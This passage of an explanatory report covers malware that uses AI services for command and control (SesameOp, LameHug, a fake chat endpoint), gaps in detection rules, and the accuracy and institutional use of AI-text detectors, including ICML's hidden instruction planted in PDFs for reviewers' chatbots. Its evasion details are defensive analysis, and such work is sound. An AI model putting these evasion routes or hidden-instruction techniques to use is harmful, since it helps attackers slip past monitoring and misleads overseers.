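1. It connected with an API key from its own configuration and looked for a storage area named after the computer. If there was none, it created one.
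2. It fetched the account's list of assistants and read the descriptions, each of which was "SLEEP", "Payload" or "Result".
3. If the description was "SLEEP", it fetched a message that set how long to wait. If it was "Payload", it fetched an order and then deleted both the message and the assistant.
4. It decrypted and decompressed the order and ran it on the computer.
5. It compressed and encrypted the output, posted it as a new message, and created an assistant with the description "Result" so that the attackers could find it.

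This is full command and control (C2) over a legitimate service, much like the spreadsheets with a tab for each victim. The organisation could see one of its computers exchanging encrypted data with OpenAI. OpenAI could see the account, but the messages in it were encrypted too. OpenAI disabled the API key and the account after Microsoft shared its findings.

Microsoft's investigators found SesameOp while examining an intrusion, not through its traffic to OpenAI. They had already discovered web shells, small programs on internal servers that run commands for an intruder, and had traced the commands to utilities belonging to Visual Studio, Microsoft's software for programmers. The attackers had made these genuine utilities load malicious libraries (files of code that a program uses while it runs). The investigators then searched for other Visual Studio utilities that loaded unusual libraries,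 and SesameOp was one of the files they found.

That search also relied on rarity, but of a kind that AI adoption barely affects, because a Visual Studio utility loads much the same libraries whether or not staff use chatbots. The one endpoint alert that Microsoft lists for this threat is also based on how the library is loaded and doesn't mention OpenAI.

The case doesn't prove that monitoring AI traffic would have failed. Microsoft does not report whether anyone at the organisation was checking connections to OpenAI during those months, or how many of its other computers made such connections. If nobody there had a reason to use the API, a single lookup of the API's address could have exposed the intruders much earlier.

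Microsoft stressed that SesameOp exploited no flaw in OpenAI's product. OpenAI was due to retire the Assistants API, which SesameOp used, in August 2026, but attackers can use any AI service that stores text for its customers in the same way.

### Malware that requested commands from a model

LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team identified in the same month as SesameOp, did use a model. According to *From Prompt to Payload*, an analysis by Splunk, which makes software for searching security logs, victims received the malware in phishing emails. Some copies posed as an AI image generator, with filenames such as "AI_image_generator_v0.95.exe", and one of these produced images through Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

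While the victim typed in ideas for pictures, a hidden part of the program used Hugging Face to ask a Qwen coding model for Windows commands that would collect information about the computer and copy documents from several folders into one. The malware then ran whatever the model returned. The disguise also made the traffic look innocent, because anyone checking the computer would expect an AI image generator to contact an AI service.

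One variant sent the stolen documents to the attackers' server over SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, and another uploaded them to a website. A monitor that ignored all Hugging Face traffic could still have noticed these connections because they went to unfamiliar servers, as command-and-control (C2) traffic traditionally did.

The commands also left evidence on the computer. Splunk's analysis presents eight searches for finding LameHug, and seven of them look for what the commands do, such as listing the memory chips or copying large numbers of documents. These seven searches apply whether a person or a model wrote the commands. They can still produce false alarms, because administrators run some of the same commands to take inventory. They may also miss a command if a model phrases it in a way the search doesn't cover.

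The eighth search looks for AI traffic and fires when Python, PowerShell or one of a few other programs that can run commands looks up router.huggingface.co. Splunk's *command and control*, a page in its catalogue of detection rules, classes this search as an "Anomaly". The label fits, because a data scientist who calls a Hugging Face model from Python triggers the search just as malware does. The search can also miss LameHug itself, since a copy that runs under the name of the fake image generator matches none of the listed programs.

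### An address that only looked like an AI service

Akamai's researchers were looking for malware that used language models when they found a malicious file that first tried to reach a server by its IP address. If that failed, it contacted a server on Tencent's cloud at an address ending in "/v1/chat/completions". OpenAI introduced that ending for chat requests, and many other providers have copied it so that software written for OpenAI will work with their models too.

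A normal chat request includes a key, the name of a model and a list of messages. This malware sent only a string of scrambled text. The researchers decoded it and found what appeared to be a first report on the victim's computer. The malware could also take screenshots, steal files, add an administrator account and run any command the attackers sent. Akamai compared the request with traffic at the 151 endpoints in its customers' data. Formats varied slightly, with some services using "query" in place of "messages", but all of them were much closer to the standard than the malware's request was.

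The malformed request is strong evidence for anyone who can see it, and would remain so even if every office used AI, because legitimate software has no reason to send a chat service a request it cannot answer. However, Akamai noticed the flaw while analysing a file that VirusTotal had already marked as malicious, so the discovery doesn't show that a company would have spotted the request in its own traffic. An attacker could also easily fix the mistake by putting the scrambled text in a properly formatted message and adding a made-up key.

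The disguise would probably work best against a defender who logs full web addresses but never examines the contents of the traffic. If the connection is encrypted, a network monitor sees only the name of a Tencent server, which doesn't look like an AI service. If the company decrypts the traffic, it can see the familiar ending of the address but also the missing fields. Akamai suggests that the attackers wanted to look legitimate to defenders, but calls this speculation.

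Akamai recommends checking the format of chat requests and flagging those that go to nonstandard domains. The domain check requires a list of the AI services that staff are supposed to use. It would have caught this malware even if the request had been perfectly formatted, as long as the company could read the full address and had no legitimate reason to contact that Tencent server.

### How normal traffic hides a backdoor

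Request volume is another possible signal, since a backdoor has to keep checking for orders. A backdoor that contacts an AI service every five minutes, day and night, makes 288 requests a day. Whether anybody notices depends on how many requests the company normally makes and how much that number varies from day to day.

The simplest assumption is that normal requests follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate. Its standard deviation, a measure of variation, is the square root of the average. For a company that averages 10,000 requests a day, the standard deviation would be 100, and the backdoor's 288 requests would put the total 2.9 standard deviations above the average.

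Real traffic varies more than this because fewer staff work at weekends and a single employee's automated job can send thousands of requests in an hour. The last column of the table therefore uses an illustrative standard deviation of 10% of the average.

| Normal requests a day | Standard deviation if Poisson | Size of 288 extra requests, in Poisson standard deviations | Size if the standard deviation is 10% of the average |
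|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 9.1 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.003 |

An alarm set at three standard deviations would catch the backdoor at up to about 9,200 normal requests a day under the Poisson assumption, and up to 960 with the larger variation. The attacker behaves the same way in all of these rows, but the 288 requests become harder to detect as legitimate traffic grows. This happens faster when the variation grows in proportion to the traffic.

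An attacker can also make a backdoor send requests less often. SesameOp's operators could change its waiting time whenever they liked through the messages they left at OpenAI. A backdoor that made one request an hour would add 24 a day, which is less than one standard deviation for a network that averages 1,000, even under the Poisson assumption. Each of SesameOp's check-ins needed several API requests, and Microsoft doesn't give the interval between them. The requests would also be difficult to count from outside, because several can share one encrypted connection.

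A backdoor whose traffic volume looks normal may still be detectable because it sends requests at regular intervals. Few people send a request every five minutes at three in the morning, but scheduled jobs and AI agents that work overnight do. Akamai lists a growing tolerance for machine-generated traffic among the trends that favour attackers.

Breaking the traffic down by computer or program recovers some of the signal. If a million daily requests come from 5,000 computers, the average is 200 per computer, and an extra 288 more than doubles one machine's total. Under the Poisson assumption, that increase is about 20 standard deviations. Some employees will still cause false alarms because they send far more requests than others and start new projects without warning. Most programs, though, never contact an AI service, so even one request from them is unusual.

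### Elastic's rule for suspicious programs

Elastic, a search and security software company, published a public detection rule in September 2025 that tries to use this contrast. The rule, *Connection to Common Large Language Model Endpoints*, cites LameHug as its reference. It fires if a computer looks up the name of an AI service and the program responsible looks suspicious, unless an exemption applies.

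The first version of Elastic's list had 34 names, some of them patterns covering several addresses. By October 2026, Elastic had expanded it to 128, covering the large AI companies, dozens of smaller providers, consumer chatbots and OpenClaw, an AI agent. One of the later additions was router.huggingface.co, the address that Splunk uses to search for LameHug. Some names on the current list have many uses unrelated to AI, such as api.cloudflare.com, through which customers manage Cloudflare's web services. The list does not include the Tencent server that Akamai found. Defenders can only list addresses they know about, and a longer list gives legitimate programs more ways to set off the alarm.

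Three kinds of program count as suspicious:

- programs that can run scripts or other code, such as PowerShell, Python, Node.js and Java, along with several Windows utilities
- programs that carry the digital signature of AutoIt Consulting, the OpenJS Foundation or the Python Software Foundation, whose software runs scripts
- programs in certain locations, such as users' own folders, that have no signature or an untrusted one

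A digital signature identifies a file's publisher and shows whether anyone has changed the file since it was signed. Malware often lacks a valid signature, but so do many small tools that programmers write for themselves.

Even the first version of the rule therefore did not treat AI use as suspicious in itself, and opening ChatGPT in Chrome would not trigger it. Elastic assumed only that legitimate scripts and unsigned programs seldom contact AI services. That assumption may have been reasonable in many offices when Elastic wrote the rule, but it becomes less so as employees write scripts that call models.

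From the start, the rule exempted everything in Windows' Program Files folders, where most installed software goes, and several browsers that can run from a user's own folder. It also exempted trusted files signed by Google, Mozilla, Anthropic and a few other companies. Four days after creating the rule, Elastic rewrote the test for unsigned programs. The original test covered any program in the chosen locations whose signature was not confirmed as trusted. The new one requires the signature to be recorded as untrusted or missing, which appears to exempt programs with no signature information in the log.

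A later exemption contradicts one of the rule's own grounds for suspicion. Version 2 of Elastic's rule treats a signature from the OpenJS Foundation, which oversees the JavaScript runtime Node.js, as suspicious without exemption. Version 6, which Elastic had released by May 2026, keeps this criterion but exempts any trusted file that carries the signature. A genuine copy of Node.js is therefore exempt, and the criterion can set off the rule only for a file whose OpenJS signature fails the trust check.

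Elastic doesn't give a reason for the change in the rule's published versions, but it probably made the change because legitimate AI tools also run on Node.js. Elastic's *Update v8.19.20*, a list of rule changes from April 2026, describes OpenClaw as one such tool. The new exemption probably matters most on Macs, which the rule had begun to cover by version 6, and for copies of Node.js in unusual places. It matters less for standard Windows installations because the installer puts Node.js in Program Files, which was already exempt.

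A signature is much harder to copy than a filename, which many of the exclusions studied by Dhananjeyan and Kumaran relied on. But the signature on Node.js doesn't cover the scripts it runs, so an intruder can use a genuine copy to run a malicious script that calls an AI model, and the rule will ignore it.

The rule produces many alerts despite its exemptions. Its October 2026 version has the labels "Noise: High" and "Profile: Aggressive". Elastic's *Prebuilt rule components* explains that Elastic calculates such labels from data on how its rules behave across all deployments, and that "Aggressive" rules suit teams that can absorb a high volume of alerts or plan to adjust the rule. The labels therefore reflect real networks, but they don't show how many alerts the rule produces or what share of them come from misuse. They also can't show that the noise has increased, because earlier versions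 had no such labels.

For comparison, Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* is labeled "Noise: Medium" and "Profile: Recommended". The rule flags AI programs on Macs when they connect to domains that are new for them. Ordinary use of a familiar AI service does not trigger it, so the spread of legitimate AI use weakens it less. However, it would not detect malware that contacted an AI service from another program.

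The October version of the connection rule is also labeled "Threat: Unauthorized AI Usage". The rule works considerably better for finding staff who use AI services without permission than for finding malware. When a company is looking for unauthorized use, an alarm triggered by an accountant's unapproved script is correct. As such scripts spread, the security team has more work, but the rule's precision doesn't fall.

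The rule covers the malware cases unevenly. An unsigned copy of LameHug running from a user's folder would trigger the current version. SesameOp probably would not, even though OpenAI's address has been on the list from the beginning. It ran inside a genuine Visual Studio utility, and the rule names only one program of that kind, MSBuild, which it exempts when the file is in Program Files. SesameOp also used the company's web proxy unless its configuration specified another. A proxy forwards web requests for other computers and usually looks up the destination itself, in which case the infected computer would leave no DNS lookup for the rule to find.

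### Which program is calling

Microsoft's advice for finding activity like SesameOp's includes a search for every recorded connection to api.openai.com from any program, not only those already considered suspicious. The resulting table has one row per program, showing the total number of connections, the number of days on which they occurred and the number of computers involved.

An invented company with 10,000 computers might get the following result for a month.

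| Program | Connections | Days | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-processor add-in | 1,200,000 | 22 | 5,800 |
| Code editor | 640,000 | 30 | 610 |
| Python | 150,000 | 30 | 140 |
| Visual Studio utility | 8,640 | 30 | 1 |

The last row of the table is a backdoor that checks in every five minutes. It accounts for about 0.4% of the connections, too little to notice in the company's total. It stands out in the table because only one computer runs that program in this way, and it does so every day, including weekends. Searching for the programs that use AI, rather than the computers, reduces the number of innocent results from thousands to a few.

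This works like the alarm on Notion traffic in a company with few Notion users, except that the program is rare instead of the service. Even if the utility also contacted OpenAI from two other computers where developers were testing it, an analyst would have only three computers to check.

A rare program is only a reason to look more closely, because employees who try a new AI tool also create rows with a single computer. In a company with many programmers, such rows may appear every week. Microsoft's search sets no threshold and raises no alarm, so it relies on an analyst who has time to read the table and knows the company's software well enough to recognise an odd row.

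Attackers can avoid adding an unusual row to the table. The search identifies programs by filename, so it would group malware that used the code editor's filename with the editor in the second row. Checking the file's location or signature as well would expose a crude imitation, but SesameOp ran inside a real Microsoft utility and would have passed both checks. The table would have listed it under the utility's name, which would look strange on a computer in the accounts department, but perhaps not in a team that was building AI features with Visual Studio.

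The search also covers only OpenAI's API, so it would miss both LameHug's requests to Hugging Face and Akamai's imitation address. A company would have to extend it to every other provider that attackers might use. If the malware relays its traffic through another computer, the connection to OpenAI may appear under that computer's name and program instead.

Adoption weakens this signal too, one program at a time. When a software company adds AI features to a program, every computer running it gains a legitimate reason to contact an AI service. The word-processor add-in in the invented table might have been a single suspicious row two years earlier. An attacker who took it over now could hide among 5,800 computers. Defenders would then have to look inside the program for something still unusual, as Microsoft's investigators did when they searched for unexpected libraries.

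## Detectors of AI-written text

A company's network monitor can record that somebody contacted an AI service but usually can't read the reply. Teachers, editors and conference organisers, by contrast, have the finished text but no record of how its author produced it. Many of them use detectors, which are programs that estimate from the wording whether a language model wrote a document.

AI-written text was a sign of cheating when few honest people wrote with chatbots. That sign has weakened as legitimate use has spread, even though the best detectors now recognise AI-written text very accurately.

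### How detectors work

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and choosing among the likelier ones. A detector can apply the same calculation to a finished text:

1. It feeds the opening words to a language model and notes the probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next.
2. It repeats this for every word in the text.
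3. It averages the logarithms of these probabilities and converts the average into a score called perplexity. If the typical word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20.
4. If the perplexity is below a chosen threshold, it labels the text AI-written.

Detecting AI text by its predictability works to the extent that people choose less predictable words than models do. But some subjects make any text about them unpredictable, even text written by a model. A later detector called Binoculars therefore compares how surprising a text's words are with how surprising a second model's word choices would have been at the same points.

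To build a trained classifier, a developer collects human-written documents, has language models write counterparts, and trains a neural network to tell the two apart. The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero work this way (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*). Pangram divides a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags each window that it considers at least 75% likely to contain AI text. The document's score is the share of windows flagged. A score of 100% therefore doesn't mean that AI wrote every word, according to NeurIPS (2026), an AI conference that used Pangram to screen submissions.

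General-purpose models can now detect AI-written text on request. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single document and asked who had written it. The leading models matched Pangram and, unlike Pangram, gave reasons and quoted the passages they relied on.

A watermark is a hidden pattern added to text as a model generates it. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each word, and the model chooses more often from the preferred half. Anyone with the key can then count the preferred words. A 200-word text by a person would contain about 100 of them, and chance would produce 140 or more only about once in 100 million texts. Wider AI use doesn't weaken this evidence, because a person writing without the model can't follow the key. But the method covers only models whose developers add the watermark, and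 rewriting the text can remove it.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used a different kind of watermark in 2026 to catch peer reviewers who gave papers to a chatbot. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers drew two phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, for any language model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of drawing a particular pair is below one in ten billion. Like the code of a known virus, the pair is a signature that honest people have almost no reason to produce.

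### Counting favoured words

Language models overuse certain words, most famously "delve". People use these words too, so they cannot show whether a particular author used AI, but their frequency across a literature can show how much of it was written or edited with a model.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, applied this method to 1.19 million biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025, using 379 marker words that became unusually common after ChatGPT appeared. From the frequency of one marker word, "these", in 2018 to 2022, they projected that 33% of abstracts would have contained it in December 2025 if language models had not existed, but 50% did.

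So 67% of abstracts should have lacked the word, and 17 percentage points of them had gained it. Even if AI inserted "these" into every abstract it touched, it must have touched at least 17 ÷ 67, or 25%, of them. In general:

share written with AI ≥ (observed frequency − expected frequency) ÷ (1 − expected frequency)

A single word gives a low bound because AI often edits an abstract without adding that word. The researchers therefore counted abstracts that contained any word from a set, tried sets of different sizes, and kept the one that gave the highest bound without too much statistical error. In simulations with a known true share, the result was always within two percentage points of it.

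### Error rates

In the studies below, a false positive is a human-written text that a detector labels AI-written, whether or not using AI would have broken a rule.

Early detectors had a reputation for inaccuracy. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. In the same year, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of them as AI-written. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes the study, attributes the errors to low perplexity, since people with a limited vocabulary write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the detectors flagged fewer of them.

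The best current detectors are far more accurate on text written entirely by humans or entirely by AI than on mixed text. Desai and colleagues tested them on documents from 24 public collections. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human-written English documents, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. With a sample of that size, Pangram's true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer, but Pangram also did well in other tests. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI texts, although a test that small could easily miss a false positive rate of 1%. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranks Pangram first and GPTZero second among seven detectors.

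Free detectors differ widely in how often they mistake human writing for AI text. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 of them on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT's release. The false positive rate was close to 100% for four simple detectors that measure how predictable the text is, 25% for the more refined Fast-DetectGPT, and 0.0% for Binoculars. The researchers used each detector as its makers supplied it, so some of the worst results may reflect badly chosen thresholds.

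They also tested the same manuscripts after a native speaker had edited them. Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose from 25% to 32%, while that of MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 17% to 8%. Since the writers and the content stayed the same, these detectors were responding to style. The study did not cover the commercial products that universities buy. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells one, responded to the 2023 findings by saying that its tool treats non-native writers differently only in texts under 300 words.

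Text that a person wrote and a model then edited causes the most trouble for detectors. Saha and colleagues had models polish peer reviews from 2013 to 2017. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) did something similar with research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. They also ran the AI versions through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors.

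| Text | Study | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | Saha and colleagues | 0% | 1% |
| Human reviews, polished by AI | Saha and colleagues | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Reviews wholly by AI | Saha and colleagues | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Human abstracts | Karr and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| Human abstracts, reworded by AI | Karr and colleagues | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Abstracts that AI wrote from the article | Karr and colleagues | 97.4% | 84.3% |
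| AI versions of abstracts after a humanizer | Karr and colleagues | 1.5% | 4.0% |

The two studies agree on the extremes, but their results for edited text differ by a factor of more than ten. Much of the gap probably comes from how each defined editing. Saha and colleagues told the model to preserve the content and improve the grammar, flow and clarity, and counted only documents that the detector labelled "AI" rather than "Mixed". Karr and colleagues asked for a rewrite that sounded more human, and counted every score of at least 50%. A student who asks a chatbot to "improve this" could get either kind of edit without knowing it.

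The studies also disagree about how well humanizers evade detection. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram still labelled 92.8% of disguised AI reviews as "AI" or "Mixed". Their study used a different method of disguise on longer texts, so the near-total evasion that Karr and colleagues found with one commercial humanizer may not be typical.

Part of the difficulty is disagreement over what counts as AI-written text, which better software cannot resolve. Desai and colleagues counted any text that had passed through a model as AI prose, even when the model had changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. Labeling a lightly edited essay as human-written is therefore an error under the first definition but can be correct under the second.

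The way institutions use a detector's output can also raise the error rate. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), counting "Mixed" labels and low-confidence results as AI use raised GPTZero's false positive rate per essay tenfold. Applicants also submit several essays. If that rate is 1% and errors are independent, an honest applicant with five essays has a 4.9% chance of being flagged at least once.

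### AI use and misuse

Suppose an institution receives 10,000 documents, and 200 of them are misuse written entirely by AI, such as essays by students who had AI do the thinking they were supposed to do themselves. A detector catches 95% of AI-written documents and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. The table shows what happens as other authors start using AI legitimately.

| Share of documents written with AI | Flags | Flags that are right about AI | Flags that mark misuse | Likelihood ratio for misuse |
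|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 570 | 83% | 33% | 24.5 |
| 20% | 1,980 | 96% | 9.6% | 5.2 |
| 60% | 5,740 | 99% | 3.3% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 8,560 | 99.9% | 2.2% | 1.1 |

When 5% of the documents are AI-written, the detector flags 475 of the 500 AI-written documents and 95 of the 9,500 human-written ones. These 570 flagged documents include 190 of the 200 cases of misuse. When 60% are AI-written, the detector flags 5,700 AI-written documents and only 40 human-written ones. Nearly all the flagged documents are then correctly identified as AI-written, but the same 190 cases of misuse are now among 5,740 flagged documents.

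Anyone who judges the detector by whether flagged texts are AI-written will conclude that it has improved. Even a perfect detector would hardly help. If 60% of documents were AI-written, it would flag 6,000, of which 200, still 3.3%, would be misuse. The example assumes that misuse stays at 200 documents. As with the compromised devices, precision would fall less if misuse also grew.

Detectors can recover some of the signal by testing for something closer to the misuse itself. A teacher may not mind if a chatbot tidied a student's sentences but may object strongly if it supplied the argument. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately who had written a document's prose and who had come up with its ideas. Across their whole collection, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was right about the ideas 90% of the time. On a smaller sample, models differed widely in how well they recognised texts in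 which people had written out a model's ideas in their own words. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 98% of these, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon only 30%. Such a test would not flag a student who used a chatbot only to improve grammar, but a positive result would become weaker evidence of misuse if teachers came to accept brainstorming with a chatbot.

### How much text AI now writes

Biomedical research is already close to the last row of the table. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that AI was used somewhere in 19% of full papers in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, reaching 89% in December 2025. These estimates include any help that left a trace in the vocabulary, even translation and light editing. In passages of equal length, AI use was more common in Discussion sections (68%) than in Methods sections (32%). In 2025, it ranged from 28% in the United Kingdom to 85% in South Korea,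 which is consistent with many researchers using AI to write in a second language.

These numbers are higher than earlier ones partly because the method changed. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) estimated a lower bound of 10% for the share of 2024 abstracts processed with AI. The newer method gives 31% for abstracts in that year. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, cited by Holzwarth and colleagues, more than 70% of respondents said they used AI to help them write, which supports the higher range.

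The best-known figure for peer reviews comes from Pangram's developer, which reported that AI had fully generated 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Saha and colleagues warn that this probably includes reviews that AI wrote only in part. Even if reviewers had polished all the other reviews with AI, Pangram's 3.1% error rate on such text would account for only two or three of the 21 percentage points. Reviews that a chatbot expanded from the reviewer's notes are a larger source of uncertainty. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) adds that labelling every review as either human or AI probably understates how many reviewers had some assistance. The 21% may therefore overstate how many reviews AI fully generated while understating how many involved AI at all.

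The NeurIPS organisers ran the detector Pangram on two years of submissions. Among position papers, which argue for a view, the share with at least half their text windows flagged rose from 28.5% in 2025 to 70.5% in 2026. In a track for datasets and evaluations, it rose from 5.6% to 43.7%. As a check, the organisers also ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT, and none had half or more of its windows flagged.

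Newspapers used much less AI in 2025. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers had published online between June and September of that year. Pangram labelled 9.1% partly or fully AI-generated. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Some of this use was openly routine, such as automated weather reports, but only seven of the 200 flagged articles that the researchers read disclosed any use of AI.

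News articles flagged as AI-written were 8.2 times as likely as others to contain made-up claims, so the flag did carry some information about quality. But an editor can check an article's claims directly, which also catches errors that people make without AI.

### When people write like the models

The strongest evidence that people pick up the models' phrasing comes from speech, because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into an unscripted conversation.

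In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts, using software to screen out scripted episodes. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a comparison from other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the comparison. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the evidence was statistically convincing for only 13 of them.

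In an experiment by the same researchers, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

Together, these results are good evidence that people absorb words from chatbots, but weaker evidence about how far the language as a whole has changed. Use of "delve" rose by only 9% in a sample of podcasts on all subjects and fell slightly in podcasts about sport. The experiment tested memory over minutes and doesn't show that people learn more from a chatbot than from another person.

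The rise of "delve" also reversed around mid-2024, and its use fell to 15% below the comparison in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. This happened as the public learned that the word was a mark of AI writing and as a newer model replaced the one that had used it most. The newer model could explain why people stopped picking the word up, but a fall to well below the old level looks more like deliberate avoidance. Other words favoured by AI, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed common.

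Both tendencies complicate the word-counting method. For example, if people's own use of "these" had risen enough for 40% of abstracts to contain it without AI, rather than 33%, the minimum share of AI-assisted abstracts would fall from 25% to 17%. Avoidance has the opposite effect. Holzwarth and colleagues say they cannot tell which effect is stronger, but believe both are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing.

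The effect on detectors' false positive rates is harder to measure. Researchers calculate these rates on old texts because they know people wrote them, but this doesn't measure how often detectors flag the writing of someone who has read chatbot prose for four years. When Karr and colleagues tested unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%, compared with none from a decade earlier. Pangram's flag rate was 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Most of the increase since the earlier abstracts probably comes from real AI use, but some could come from people who now write a little more like the models, and the researchers had no way to separate the two.

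### Where the rules forbid AI

In an exam that bans AI, any use of it is misuse, so the table's column on misuse does not apply. A detector's flag is as relevant as it ever was, however many people use AI elsewhere. The remaining issues are how often the detector is wrong and whether anyone can prove that it is right.

The share of accusations that are false still depends on the base rate of AI use. If 100 of 10,000 exam candidates use AI, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others produces 95 correct accusations and 99 false ones. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, it would produce about one false accusation, so the choice of detector matters a great deal. Washington State University, which cancelled its detection contract in February 2026, had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in a single term. In an internal memo, the university assumed a 1% false positive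 rate and estimated almost 1,500 wrong flags, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). A rate of 0.01% would have reduced that estimate to about 15.

A more accurate detector still produces only a number, which doesn't prove that a student used AI. Goldbach (2026), who used to build plagiarism-detection tools, points out in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that a plagiarism case rests on a matching source that everybody can read. Token Runner reports that a third of the AI cases that reached Washington State's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence, though some of those students may well have used AI.

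The two AI conferences that punished forbidden AI use in 2026 took different approaches to proof. ICML acted only on reviews that contained its hidden phrases, and only against reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. It found 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers and rejected 497 papers that those reviewers had submitted. A person checked every case, partly to make sure that the reviewer wasn't just reporting the hidden instruction. The method catches only careless people, because the trick was public for most of the review period and a reviewer could avoid it by rewording the chatbot's output. The organisers accepted that they would miss many cases so that their evidence would be very hard to dispute.

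NeurIPS used the detector Pangram to enforce its position-paper track's rule that authors write the text substantially themselves and use AI only for tasks like copy-editing. To reduce false accusations, the organisers used smaller windows of about 100 words. They rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) outright, 77 of them solely because they scored 90% or more. The others scored lower, but another factor counted against them, such as a declaration that the authors had used no AI. Another 123 submissions scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors had to produce a version history showing that the substance predated the AI edits.

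Saha and colleagues think these rejections may be sound even though Pangram makes mistakes on polished text. Their 3% error rate applies to a single window, and independent errors would be very unlikely to affect most of a long paper. But the errors may not be independent, because an author's style could set off the detector in every window. Requiring a version history also shifts the burden of proof to the author, and an honest author who kept no drafts may be unable to meet it.

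### What universities and journals do

Critics make two arguments for abandoning detectors, and only one has held up well. The other, that detectors are inaccurate, often relies on results from old tools. Do, in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, and Goldbach both wrote in the second half of 2026 but rely on the 61% figure from the 2023 study.

The fairness argument against detectors doesn't depend on their error rate. *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) argues that universities should not use detectors at all, partly because a student cannot verify or rebut the output. *Catching the wrong students*, from the British education think tank HEPI, describes a case in which Turnitin flagged an international student and the university did not show the student the evidence before an oral examination. Turnitin's chief product officer has said that scores should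 not be the sole basis for a misconduct case.

Defenders of detection reply that institutions that give it up must rely on authors' own declarations. The NeurIPS organisers found such declarations insufficient because so many submissions appeared to break the rule. They also argued that authors who submit AI-generated text leave the work of checking it to reviewers. Desai and colleagues defend the literary magazine Granta as "not naive, but just a few months early" in asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story. The magazine was mocked for this in May 2026.

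Many universities are nevertheless dropping detectors or relying on them less. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore will stop using its detector in 2027 and will not treat AI probability scores as evidence of misconduct, according to CNA's *NTU to stop using 'fundamentally unreliable' AI detector from 2027* (2026). Mashabane spoke to nine South African universities for *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (2026). Some had dropped detectors, one had never adopted them, and many said a flag could not be conclusive. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) reports a similar shift in the United States.

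Unsupervised essays are no longer a good test, and giving up detectors doesn't change that. Goldbach cites research for England's university regulator that found students can use AI to complete many assessments to a high standard with little engagement of their own. He recommends that universities assess drafts and ask students to defend their work. Karr and colleagues would still allow a detector score as one input, alongside drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation.

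ICLR kept its detectors but changed how it used them. It ran two of them on more than 75,000 reviews and told the academics in charge of each paper which reviews both had labelled entirely AI-generated. The academics then assessed the quality of those reviews, and ICLR did not penalise reviewers for using AI to help with the writing if their judgements were sound. In submissions, it looked for references to publications that don't exist, which are a fault however common AI writing becomes. The automated search raised many false alarms, for example over foreign titles that authors had translated into English, so at least three people examined any flagged paper before the conference rejected it.

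## AI origin as a mark of fraud and attack

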